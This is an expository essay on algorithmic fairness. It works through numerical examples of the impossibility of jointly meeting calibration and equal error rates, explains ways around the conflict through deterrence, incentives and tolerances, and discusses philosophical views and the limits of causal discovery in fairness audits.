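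Suppose evidence scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for innocent people and 2 for offenders. The best cut-off is 1, which convicts 84% of offenders and 16% of innocent people. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other still commit crimes, predictive parity fails, because 37% of the people convicted in the first group are guilty, compared with 57% in the second.

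A court could instead convict anyone who is more likely than not to be guilty, taking the group's crime rate into account. At the same crime rates, it would require a score of 2.1 to convict someone from the first group and 1.7 to convict someone from the second. Offending would raise a person's risk of conviction by 44 percentage points in the first group and 58 in the second, instead of 68 in both, and more people would offend. A group's crime rate helps the court guess who is guilty, but individuals cannot change it through their own conduct, so using it makes conviction depend less on what they do.

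At the example's cut-off of 1, the evidence fits guilt and innocence equally well, so the person's chance of being guilty is just the group's crime rate, 10% or 20%. The model's court still convicts, because it counts wrongful convictions only through their effect on deterrence. A court that also cared about the harm to innocent people would have to weigh it against crime, and the balance could differ between groups.

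Jung and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is unlikely to be equally informative, or equally often available, for every group. If police search the groups at different rates, the paper's result still holds in one model of police behaviour, for error rates among the people searched. If the evidence is more informative for one group, the best policy generally meets none of the usual criteria. Jung and colleagues suggest treating unequal error rates as a warning that either the rule deters less crime than it could or something earlier in the process makes the evidence differ.

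A court could instead aim for equal crime rates. In the example, it could achieve them only by letting the first group's rate rise to 20%, because deterrence in the second group is already as strong as the evidence allows. Equalizing crime rates can lead to less crime than equalizing deterrence, but only if the evidence is sufficiently more informative about the group that is more inclined to offend.

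### Steering groups to the same base rate

Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, look for hiring policies that close the gap in base rates and also meet the fairness criteria afterwards. In their model, more skilled workers are more likely to be productive, but the employer sees only a noisy interview score. Workers improve their skills if the better chance of a job justifies the cost. The paper defines two goals, both measured after workers have responded:

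- *Equality of responses* means that the same share of each group is productive.
- *Equality of treatment* means that the policy meets demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency.

An employer who can choose only a cut-off cannot reach both goals if one group starts out less skilled or has higher training costs. If interviews are equally reliable for both groups, equal error rates require the same cut-off for both. A common cut-off gives the disadvantaged group no extra reason to train, so it remains behind. Somerstep and colleagues prove that in Coate and Loury's model, if training costs are higher throughout one group's distribution and can be arbitrarily large, the only policies that meet all the criteria are ones under which nobody qualifies.

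The goals become compatible if the employer assesses several skills and can weight them differently for each group. In this version, some skills respond to training and others are fixed. Workers improve each trainable skill by its weight divided by their group's cost of training. Suppose groups A and B start with the same skills, which vary independently and by the same amount, but training costs B twice as much. These weights then achieve both goals:

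| Skill | Weight for A | Weight for B | Improvement in A | Improvement in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable, raises productivity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Trainable, no effect on productivity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed, raises productivity | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups improve the useful trainable skill by one unit, so they become equally productive. Training also raises the average score by 2 points in each group, through two skills in A and one double-weighted skill in B. The weights on the fixed skill give scores the same spread in both groups and the same correlation with productivity. (In each group, the squared weights add up to 4.25 and the weights on the two useful skills add up to 2.5.) Group membership is then independent of productivity and hiring jointly, so all the criteria hold.

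Somerstep and colleagues prove that such policies exist when there are enough skills of both kinds. The proof assumes that skills follow bell curves and that the groups differ either in starting skills or in training costs, but not both. In a simulation with both disadvantages, their algorithm came close to meeting the criteria.

They present this as a way to repair past inequality without treating anyone unfairly. But "equality of treatment" refers to group statistics, and the employer still applies a different rule to each group, so two applicants with identical interviews can get different decisions. In the example, group A also spends half its training budget on a skill that adds nothing to productivity. Their construction always causes some waste of this kind when training costs differ, because both groups spend the same amount and gain the same productivity, even though A could have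 gained more.

### Changing what a decision is worth

Penn and Patty use a different tool, the consequences that an institution attaches to its decisions. In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with a requirement, such as declaring all their income. Complying has a private cost, c. The institution then sees a noisy score and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. The *stakes*, r, are how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than an unfavourable one. A positive is someone who complies, so TPR is the chance of a favourable decision for people who comply, and FPR is the chance for people who don't.

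Someone who complies can expect r × TPR − c, and someone who doesn't can expect r × FPR. A person therefore complies if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

and the group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are at or below that amount.

Suppose that costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. (People with negative costs would comply even without a reward.) The classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. With stakes of 2, everyone whose cost is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 complies:

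| | Group X, stakes of 2 | Group Y, stakes of 2 | Group Y, stakes of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which people comply | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share who comply | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Share with a favourable decision | 72% | 55% | 72% |
| Favourable decisions that are correct (PPV) | 93% | 73% | 93% |
| Unfavourable decisions that are correct | 40% | 78% | 40% |

With equal stakes, the base rates differ and predictive parity fails, as the theorems require. Doubling the stakes for group Y makes the base rates equal, and all three families of criteria then hold, even though the classifier is far from perfect and its error rates have not changed.

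Penn and Patty prove that, in their model, for any two groups there are a better-than-chance classifier and stakes for each group that together satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity once people have responded. They also satisfy *aligned incentives*, which means that neither group complies less than it would if decisions had no consequences.

The proof first equalizes the groups' error rates by randomizing some decisions. Suppose 90% of compliers and 20% of non-compliers get high scores in group X, compared with 70% and 40% in group Y. The proof's method gives favourable decisions to 79% of high scorers and 43% of low scorers in X, and to all high scorers and 17% of low scorers in Y. Both groups then have a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 50%.

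The next step in the proof is to equalize the base rates by setting the stakes at zero for the group that complies more readily and raising them for the other group until the rates match. Higher stakes for both groups would also work. In the example with error rates of 80% and 30%, any two stakes that differ by 2 produce equal compliance, and stakes of 0 and 2 would bring both groups to 50%.

Penn and Patty use this method to show what is possible, but they don't recommend it. Blurring the scores makes compliance less rewarding. In group X, complying raised the chance of a favourable decision by 70 percentage points before the blurring and by only 25 after it, so the stakes must be 2.8 times as high to give people the same incentive to comply.

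### When equal stakes are enough

A corollary shows that the institution can reconcile the two criteria with equal stakes unless one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, meaning that at every amount, a smaller share of that group has costs at or below it. Without such a difference, there is at least one amount for which both groups have the same share of people with costs at or below it, and equal stakes can bring both groups to that point.

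If that cost is negative, however, the institution has to discourage compliance to reach it. Equalized odds, predictive parity, equal stakes and aligned incentives can therefore all hold only if the shares match at a cost of zero or more. Penn and Patty give three examples, shown here with the same TPR of 80% and FPR of 30%:

| Costs in X (average, standard deviation) | Costs in Y | Cost at which shares match | Equal stakes needed | Compliance without stakes (X, Y) | Compliance with stakes (both) |
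|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | None | Impossible | 50%, 16% | – |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 50%, 16% | 84% |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | −2 | −4 | 50%, 84% | 16% |

In the second row, costs in group Y are higher on average but less spread out, so strong incentives lead nearly all of its members to comply, while some members of X still do not. In the third row, the institution would have to make the favourable decision a burden, and compliance would collapse in both groups.

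Penn and Patty point out that the second case survives small changes in people's costs, which shift the stakes at which both groups comply at the same rate but don't eliminate them. The institution still has to find those stakes. With stakes of 3 instead of 4, 77% of group X and 69% of group Y would comply, and the criteria would conflict again. Since people's costs are private, the institution would need to learn how each group responds to different stakes, perhaps by trying several.

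### Unequal consequences for the same decision

When stakes have to differ between groups, the conflict between the criteria becomes a conflict over how the institution treats people after classifying them. Suppose the institution creates the stakes through fines, and one unit of stakes is $1,000. An unfavourable decision then costs a member of X $2,000 and a member of Y $4,000. In both groups, 20% of the people who comply get that decision by mistake, so the average loss to a person who complies is $400 in X and $800 in Y. Equal error rates meant equal harm under Chouldechova's measure because it assumed equal penalties, but they don't here because the fines differ.

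The institution could create the same incentives with rewards of $2,000 and $4,000. Behaviour in the model would be the same, but now members of X would have the grievance, because they would get half as much for the same decision. The criteria hold under both schemes, so they are no basis for choosing between them.

Penn and Patty note that some institutions already vary consequences, through fines that rise with income and benefits that depend on need. Adjusting for a person's circumstances is easier to defend than adjusting for race, but these policies would equalize base rates between racial groups only if income or need accounted for the whole difference in compliance. Penn and Patty leave the question of whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy to law and moral judgement.

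All three ways of avoiding the impossibility use group membership. Coate and Loury pay one group a bonus, Somerstep and colleagues weight skills differently by group, and Penn and Patty vary the stakes by group. Group membership is unnecessary only when the two groups' costs happen to match at a suitable point.

### Behaviour that cannot respond

Penn and Patty limit their model to behaviour that people choose while anticipating the classifier, such as paying taxes, following regulations or qualifying for a benefit. The model does not apply to things that are already settled, such as a medical diagnosis or a criminal record. For example, raising the stakes of a cancer screening would not make two groups equally likely to have cancer.

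COMPAS falls outside the model for a related reason. A court rates defendants before they have the chance to reoffend, so staying out of trouble later cannot improve that rating. In both Jung and colleagues' model and Penn and Patty's, the incentive exists because conduct affects the evidence the classifier uses. A risk score could still influence behaviour, for example if defendants expect a future court to look at their record, but neither model includes that effect. Jung and colleagues' theorem therefore gives ProPublica's criterion no direct support for COMPAS, the case that made the criterion famous, although it may apply to the verdict at a trial.

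Even when behaviour can respond, the response may take years. Somerstep and colleagues interpret their results as describing a workforce in which new workers gradually replace old ones. Suppose careers last 40 years, people train only at the start, and a new policy raises the share of new workers in group B who train from 40% to 60%, the level in group A. The base rate in B reaches 45% after 10 years, 50% after 20, and 60% only after 40. Until then, the employer has to choose between the conflicting criteria. Tax compliance could change faster, since people decide each year whether to comply.

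### Evidence that outcomes respond

There is good evidence that judgements about people can change how they perform. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) studied cashiers in a French grocery chain whose schedules paired them with different managers almost at random, and used a test of unconscious associations to identify biased managers. Minority cashiers were absent more often, spent less time at work and scanned items more slowly when they worked with biased managers. Majority cashiers showed no such change. The scanning data would accurately record the minority cashiers' slower work, but the manager would be part of the cause. However, these managers were human, and the cashiers were not responding to a known decision rule.

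Algorithmic scores can have a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) told people the scores an algorithm had given them. People's behaviour moved towards what the scores predicted, even when the scores were badly wrong. Disclosure, which is usually meant to protect people from errors, therefore made inaccurate predictions more accurate.

Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created artificial labour markets in which firms came to discriminate against one group of workers. They then paid firms to hire from that group. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination while firms received them, and their size and length made little difference. In Coate and Loury's theory, by contrast, large subsidies can lead employers to lower their standards so far that workers have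 less reason to train.

*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a widely used score. When someone applies for credit, the lender's check on their record can lower their score. Under one scoring rule, checks within 14 days count as one, so an additional check lowers the score only if it falls outside that window. The study compared people whose additional check came just before the deadline with those whose check came just after it. An extra counted check lowered scores by five points on average. It did not make people with clean records more likely to default, but among people with earlier negative marks, such as missed payments, it raised the default rate over two years by 3.2 percentage points. For this second group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling.

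This effect could widen a gap between groups. If 40% of one group and 20% of another had black marks, and everyone's score fell by the same five points, the default rate would rise by about 1.3 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second. A lower score worsens borrowers' finances, and higher stakes could worsen them further. Penn and Patty's formula does not describe this process, because the borrowers are not choosing to default in response to an incentive.

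Duarte and Fonseca also show that the company producing a score may have little reason to prevent such defaults. If it wants accurate forecasts, it should try to limit them. But if it wants the score to separate people who default from people who don't, each default the score causes makes the score look better.

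## What stays impossible when the true rates differ, and does the cause matter?

Suppose every label is correct, the data include everyone the tool will be used on, and nobody changes their behaviour because of the tool. If the outcome is still more common in one group, the theorems apply to the true outcomes, and no imperfect predictor can meet all the criteria. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a tool that estimates risk accurately and applies the same standard to everyone will normally have unequal error rates.

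### How risk is spread within a group

They weigh the harm a decision does against the good it does. Detaining a defendant before trial does harm, and it prevents a crime only if the defendant would have committed one. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a court should detain people whose risk of committing a crime is at least 50% and release the rest.

Imagine a court that applies this cut-off to three groups of 100 people. Half of each group has a lower risk and half has a higher one, and the court knows which half each person is in:

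| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the lower half | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Risk in the upper half | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Base rate | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |

From each of groups 1 and 2, the court detains 50 people with a 60% risk of offending, of whom 30 would have offended and 20 would not. The error rates differ only because the people it releases differ. In group 1, the people released include 40 who would not offend, so the court wrongly detains 20 of the 60 group members who would not offend. In group 2, they include 30, so it wrongly detains 20 of 50.

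Group 3 has the same base rate as group 1, so the theorems allow a predictor that meets every criterion for these two groups. This predictor does not, because its false positive rates for the two groups differ (25% and 33%).

Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. The margin is the cut-off, and testing whether a court applies the same standard to everyone means looking at the people close to the cut-off. An error rate also counts people far from it, so the rate depends on how risk is spread within the group.

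Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a medical example, using survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Diabetes affects 11% of the Asian Americans and 9% of the white Americans. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 79% of Asian Americans who don't have diabetes and 67% of white Americans who don't. Including people who do have diabetes, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be tested needlessly.

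The same paper includes a proof that for almost every combination of risk distributions, the best decisions violate both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. As with the theorem on dominated policies, "almost every" doesn't indicate how large the violations are or how much we would have to give up to remove them.

### What an error rate can still reveal

The average risk in a group always equals its base rate, but the spread around that average depends partly on how informative the recorded features are. Groups 1 and 3 could even consist of identical people. Suppose that, on the best evidence, half of each group has a 10% risk and half has a 70% risk, but the court uses a cruder test for group 1 that puts one person in six in the wrong half. Its low-risk half then has an average risk of 20% and its high-risk half 60%, as in the table. Innocent members of group 1 face more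 wrongful detentions because the court has worse evidence about them, so they have a good complaint, and the remedy is a better test.

A gap in false positive rates is an unreliable sign of this problem, however, because worse evidence can also lower the rate. If the court knew nothing about individual members of group 1, it would assign each of them a 40% risk and release them all, so their false positive rate would be zero.

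Corbett-Davies and colleagues found a similar effect in the Broward data when they predicted arrests for violent crime. Police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The model ranked black defendants by risk slightly better than white defendants (an AUC of 0.76, against 0.75), but at a cut-off of 25% its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. The researchers then blurred the scores of black defendants by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

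A group's false positive rate can also fall when the authorities treat it worse. Suppose police arrest 50 more members of group 2 who would not go on to offend, all on trivial charges, and the court releases them. The 20 people it wrongly detains are now 20 out of 100 defendants who would not offend, instead of 20 out of 50, so the false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%.

Calibrated scores can also be used to discriminate. A bank that wanted to refuse black applicants could score everyone by the average default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore their income. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, these scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate risk estimates available and, by default, a single cut-off. They allow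 different cut-offs where, for example, detention harms some people more than others.

Accurate labels don't guarantee equal accuracy either. Than (2026) proves in *No-Free-Fairness* that if outcomes in one group are inherently harder to predict, equalizing error rates raises the overall error. For example, if the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of one group and 5% of another of the same size, its overall error rate is 12.5%. Equalizing the groups' error rates would raise that to at least 20%. Than also argues that learning from limited data causes disparities even when a perfect rule exists. But the supporting theorem doesn't rule out equal error rates, because it shows only that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be at least 1/4 on average in the worst case, and equal error rates have a ratio of 1.

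### Accepting small differences

Designers could also ask for approximate equality, which changes only how large a gap is acceptable. The people and their outcomes stay the same, whereas the ways around the theorems in earlier sections relied on different labels, samples or behaviour.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score nearly meets calibration and both balance conditions, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. As the permitted gap shrinks to zero, so does the permitted departure from one of those two exceptions. When calibration is exact, the averages used in their original proof give a simple version of the limit:

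difference in base rates × (1 − D) ≤ tolerance

D is how much higher positives score than negatives, on average, within either group. The tolerance is the largest gap allowed between the groups in the average score of positives, or of negatives. A perfect predictor has a D of 1, so it meets any tolerance, however much the base rates differ. If the base rates are 50% and 40% and the tolerance is 0.05, D must be at least 0.5. In group 1 above, positives average 0.5 and negatives 0.33, so D is only 0.17. A score with a D no higher than this can meet the same tolerance only if the base rates are within 6 percentage points of each other.

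For yes/no decisions, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They let the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV each differ between groups by a few percentage points. Small gaps in several measures can absorb a moderate difference in base rates:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 70% |
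| True positive rate | 70% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 23.3% | 21.4% |

Every gap in the last three rows is 5 points or less. If the PPV and the true positive rate were both exactly 72.5% in each group, the false positive rates would be 27.5% and 18.3%.

Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of rates, in steps of one percentage point, that are consistent with Chouldechova's identity. Across all the base rates they considered, the number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many possible combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

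They then examined five real datasets, with 32 pairings of an outcome and a grouping such as sex or race. For each pairing, they asked whether any selection of people could keep all three gaps small if 30% of those selected were false positives. At least one selection size worked in all but three pairings. Keeping the gaps small was generally easier when base rates were close to each other and to 50%. In American data on travel times, base rates differed by up to 21 percentage points between racial groups, but selections of between 5% and 55% of people worked. For a German exam in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no selection size worked.

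The researchers already knew everyone's outcome when they made these selections. They showed that a suitable set of people exists, which is much easier than training a model to find those people from their recorded features.

A tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when a programme selects very few people. Suppose the base rates are 30% and 50%, and a programme selects 5 of every 100 people in each group with a PPV of 70%. The true positive rates are 11.7% and 7%, and the false positive rates are 2.1% and 3%, so every gap is below 5 points. Yet a person in the first group who needs help is 1.7 times as likely to get it as one in the second. Bell and colleagues' three measures also leave out how often negative decisions are correct. In the table above, 28% of unflagged people in the first group are positives, compared with 17.5% in the second. Deciding whether such gaps are small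 enough requires a judgement about the harm they do. With 10,000 innocent defendants in each of two groups, a 5-point gap in false positive rates means 500 more wrongful detentions in one group.

In *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), Matsui Smola and Smola consider criteria that each compare two groups' averages of some function of their recorded features. They prove that if the two groups' features are distributed differently, the groups will always fail some criterion of this kind, even if they meet every one on a finite list, however long. Groups 1 and 3, for example, have the same average risk and the same share of people above 50%, but half of group 3 has a risk above 65% and nobody in group 1 does. The proof represents the difference between the groups as an arrow and each criterion as a measurement of that arrow in one direction. If every measurement is zero, the arrow must point in a direction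 that the list leaves out. This can happen even when base rates are equal, so the problem is not a conflict between criteria. The theorem also treats any statistical difference between groups as potential unfairness, although the difference it guarantees may be morally trivial. It does not apply to every infinite list, because groups with equal shares above every possible cut-off must have the same distribution of scores.

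### Can an accurate prediction be unfair?

If some gap in error rates is unavoidable, does it wrong anybody? Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines the organisers of a caving trip who must exclude people over six feet tall, but can measure only the length of each person's stride. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Of those short enough to go, the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of 80 men and 20 of 100 women. The rates differ because men under six feet are taller on average than women under six feet, and so have longer strides. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

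The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar argument with biased coins. Suppose each person in the table of three groups holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and each group is the people in one room. Someone who predicts heads for every coin marked above 50% would have the error rates in the table, but it is hard to see whom they would have treated unfairly.

Long argues that fairness depends on the cut-off, which reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for black defendants, and a judge detains everyone who scores 8. The miscalibration is unfair because the judge is in effect detaining black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. A higher cut-off for black defendants may be right if detention harms them more, but the justification is that harm, not the base rate. Long also imagines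 a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for black defendants, making it harder for them to get the money.

He overstates one step when he claims that, under a calibrated predictor with a single cut-off, the group with the higher base rate always has the higher false positive rate. A group with half its members at 10% risk and half at 90% has a base rate of 50% but a false positive rate of 10%, below group 1's 33%.

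Another of Long's examples partly supports the other side. A teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In each section, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 and to 4 of the 10 in section 2. Filbert, who wrote one of those four, complains that section 2 was treated worse, and Long thinks Filbert is mistaken.

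But the grade a paper deserves exists before the teacher reads it, as a disease exists before a test. This differs from Hedden's coins, where the recorded chance comes first and the outcome follows from it. If the sections differed only in their mix of A and B papers, and the teacher read every paper in the same way, A papers would get Bs at the same rate in both sections, apart from chance. Rates of 10% and 40% suggest that section 2's A papers were closer to the borderline or that the teacher treated its students differently. Filbert's figures don't prove unfairness, but they give him a reason to ask for an explanation.

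*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about both criteria. It defines unfairness as discrimination that leaves members of a socially important group worse off. In one of its cases, a recommendation system with uncalibrated scores makes one group worse off in expectation. In the other, a decision-maker uses uncalibrated scores but achieves equal error rates, and neither group is worse off. An example like Long's caving trip can therefore show that fairness does not always require equal false positive rates, without showing that equal rates never matter.

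### When injustice caused the difference

Examples about heights or coins involve no history of injustice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but they think it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for estimating current risks accurately. They argue that policymakers can try to reduce the differences without pretending in the meantime that the risks are equal.

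Some evidence suggests that people's judgements of fairness depend on why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 people to rate hypothetical models for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy across the groups when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when participants had no information about separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, for example 88% and 78%, participants often thought it fairer to keep the gap. The effect of unequal amounts of training data is less clear, because the paper's abstract links such imbalances to greater acceptance of the gap, while its introduction links them to less. The researchers recruited mainly through university mailing lists, student residences and data science groups, so the results may not reflect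 wider opinion.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that using evidence that reflects an earlier injustice can compound that injustice. Suppose housing policy confined a minority to poor neighbourhoods, and poverty then raised the crime rate there. If police use that crime rate to justify more stops, innocent residents suffer first from the policy and then again from its consequences. This argument applies even if predictions based on that rate are perfectly accurate.

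One reply is that ignoring the risk also harms people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates for violent crime in Broward County would use risk cut-offs of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (Their text swaps these figures, as their discussion of the consequences makes clear.) Most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, so the people harmed by releasing higher-risk black defendants would often be black themselves and may have suffered from the same injustice. Hellman's argument gives a court a reason to hesitate, but the court still has to weigh it against harm to others.

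According to *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone hold that a predictor is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They give a gap in performance more weight when the background injustice is worse, or when injustice caused the gap. This principle explains what is wrong with using a cruder test for group 1, since a better test would help its members and harm nobody. The principle is harder to apply when improvement would mean some loss for advantaged groups, because people must decide how much loss is disproportionate. They must also choose a measure of performance, and using false positive rates would bring back the problem of infra-marginality.

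Loi and colleagues think both views miss a distinction. They compare two tools for deploying police. One uses past crime records to predict where crimes will happen, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to locate crimes that have just happened. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where more crime occurs, and expose innocent residents to more stops. Yet the first seems more troubling, even if police adjust it until the two tools have equal false positive rates. Hellman's argument applies equally to both, since injustice also contributed to the crimes the cameras record.

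Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be predictive in a similar society without the injustice. A camera would still show where a crime took place. A neighbourhood's past crime rate might predict little if segregation and lack of investment had never concentrated crime there. Records of theft at a busy station would pass the test, because crowds attract pickpockets in any society. They argue that authorities should be more cautious about punishing or restricting people based on evidence that fails the test.

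This test avoids one objection to counterfactual fairness, because it requires imagining a society without segregation rather than the same person with a different race. But nobody has observed such a society. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that we can be fairly sure eyewitnesses would still be useful and postcodes would be much less useful for predicting credit risk. Prior offences are a harder case, because unjust conditions may keep pushing the same people into crime, but some people would presumably be more inclined to offend than others in any society. If a criminal record would lose half its predictive value without injustice, a court can't use the test to decide how cautious to be.

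Passing the test also doesn't make the fairness criteria compatible. Suppose diabetes makes a drug less effective, and unequal access to healthy food and medical care has made diabetes more common in one group. The drug would work less well in diabetic patients even in a just society, so diabetes passes the test as evidence. A hospital that uses diabetes to predict who will benefit from the drug still faces unequal base rates, and therefore the same conflict between the criteria.

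Whether an accurate risk estimate is a good reason to act also depends on whether the action would burden people or support them. Loi and colleagues think that if unstable housing predicts missed appointments, a hospital should be reluctant to refuse patients treatment on that basis, but has an additional reason to offer them transport or help with housing.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, similarly argues that the impossibility seems inescapable because people consider only how to classify individuals under existing conditions. His alternative, which he calls substantive fairness, is to reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ, or to change the decision so that less depends on the classification. A court that replaced most pretrial detention with reminders and practical help would still make unequal errors, but those errors would do much less harm. Such reforms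 take time and money, however, and a judge choosing between detention and release today must still decide how much risk justifies detention.

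## How can anyone tell which account of the data is right?

Anyone who applies these results to a real court or bank has to know where its data came from, and may not be able to work that out from the data alone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) demonstrates this with two causal accounts that produce the same table of groups, outcomes and scores.

### Two stories that fit the same data

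Suppose two groups repay loans at different rates, and a lender has one other fact about each applicant. In one story that fact is a financial record, and in the other it is wealth:

record story: group — repayment — financial record

wealth story: group — wealth — repayment

In the record story, a person's financial record is linked to their group only through repayment, so a score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds. The lender can predict more accurately by also marking down everyone in the group that repays less often, which looks like profiling. In the wealth story, equally wealthy people repay equally often regardless of group, so the most accurate score is a person's wealth. Using that score seems less objectionable, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender would have to add points for members of the poorer group.

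Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the stories match. They code two equal groups as +1 and −1. In the record story, 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay. Records follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't. The most accurate score turns out to be the record plus the group's code. In the wealth story, wealth has the same distribution in each group as that sum, and a person with wealth w repays with probability 1/(1+e^(−2w)). Two applicants might then look like this:

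| | Applicant from group +1 | Applicant from group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial record (record story) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wealth (wealth story) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Most accurate score (both stories) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repayment (both stories) | 95% | 27% |

In the record story, the two applicants have identical records and the lender marks one down because of that applicant's group, while in the wealth story one applicant is much richer than the other. But groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in both stories, so a test of the score that uses only those three must give the same result in both. In both stories, the most accurate score is calibrated and fails equalized odds.

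Adding the features to the table doesn't help much. If the table has columns for records and wealth, and wealth always equals the record plus the group's code, both accounts still fit the data. The features help only someone who knows what they mean or is willing to make causal assumptions about them. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a failed fairness test as a reason to investigate, but they don't take failing as proof of unfairness or passing as proof of fairness.

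### Inferring the causal graph from data

*Causal discovery* algorithms are designed to infer a causal graph from the associations in a dataset. Anthis and Veitch's method for choosing a fairness criterion starts from such a graph, so a reliable algorithm would be very useful.

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three well-known algorithms on the same features from Adult, the census dataset on income. PC tests which variables are independent given others, and assumes that the data include every common cause. FCI runs similar tests but allows for missing common causes. GES searches for the graph that best balances fit and simplicity. The researchers then looked for paths of arrows from race, sex, age and marital status to salary:

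- PC drew an arrow from sex to salary, plus indirect paths through marital status, hours worked and other variables.
- GES kept the direct path from sex but found no path from race.
- FCI found a path with definite directions only from marital status. It left the role of race, sex and age unresolved.

None of the paths from the four attributes had definite directions in all three graphs. GES found no path from race to salary among the recorded variables. An analyst who had run only GES might report that race has no effect on salary, but the missing path does not show this, because the data leave out inherited wealth, discrimination by employers and unequal access to education.

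Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three graphs are equally plausible. They propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each fairness claim, listing the graphs considered, the known omissions and whether the finding still holds when the graph changes. They have not yet tested whether the cards affect decisions.

Other researchers have had similar trouble. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that the PC, GES and SIMY algorithms often left some arrows without a direction in their graphs of the Adult data. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (2023), Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues found that even slight differences between graphs can change the conclusion about discrimination.

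Researchers can also compare the algorithms' graphs with an expert's. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) does this with data on 299 heart failure patients. The expert's graph linked 27 pairs of variables, and the four algorithms recovered between 6 and 10 of those links. The estimated direct effect of gender on the risk of death was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with FCI's, but the first estimate had a standard deviation of more than 39 points, so the change of sign may be noise. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard, because it relies on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which these algorithms normally rule out.

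Background knowledge can rule out some accounts of the data. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) ran a causal discovery algorithm on many resampled versions of a dataset and tested classifiers for counterfactual fairness under every graph it produced. On the Adult dataset, the results at first suggested no discrimination by sex, with wide margins of error. The researchers then excluded graphs in which variables such as occupation or education affect a person's age, sex, race or native country, and the results showed with high confidence that the classifiers treated women unfairly.

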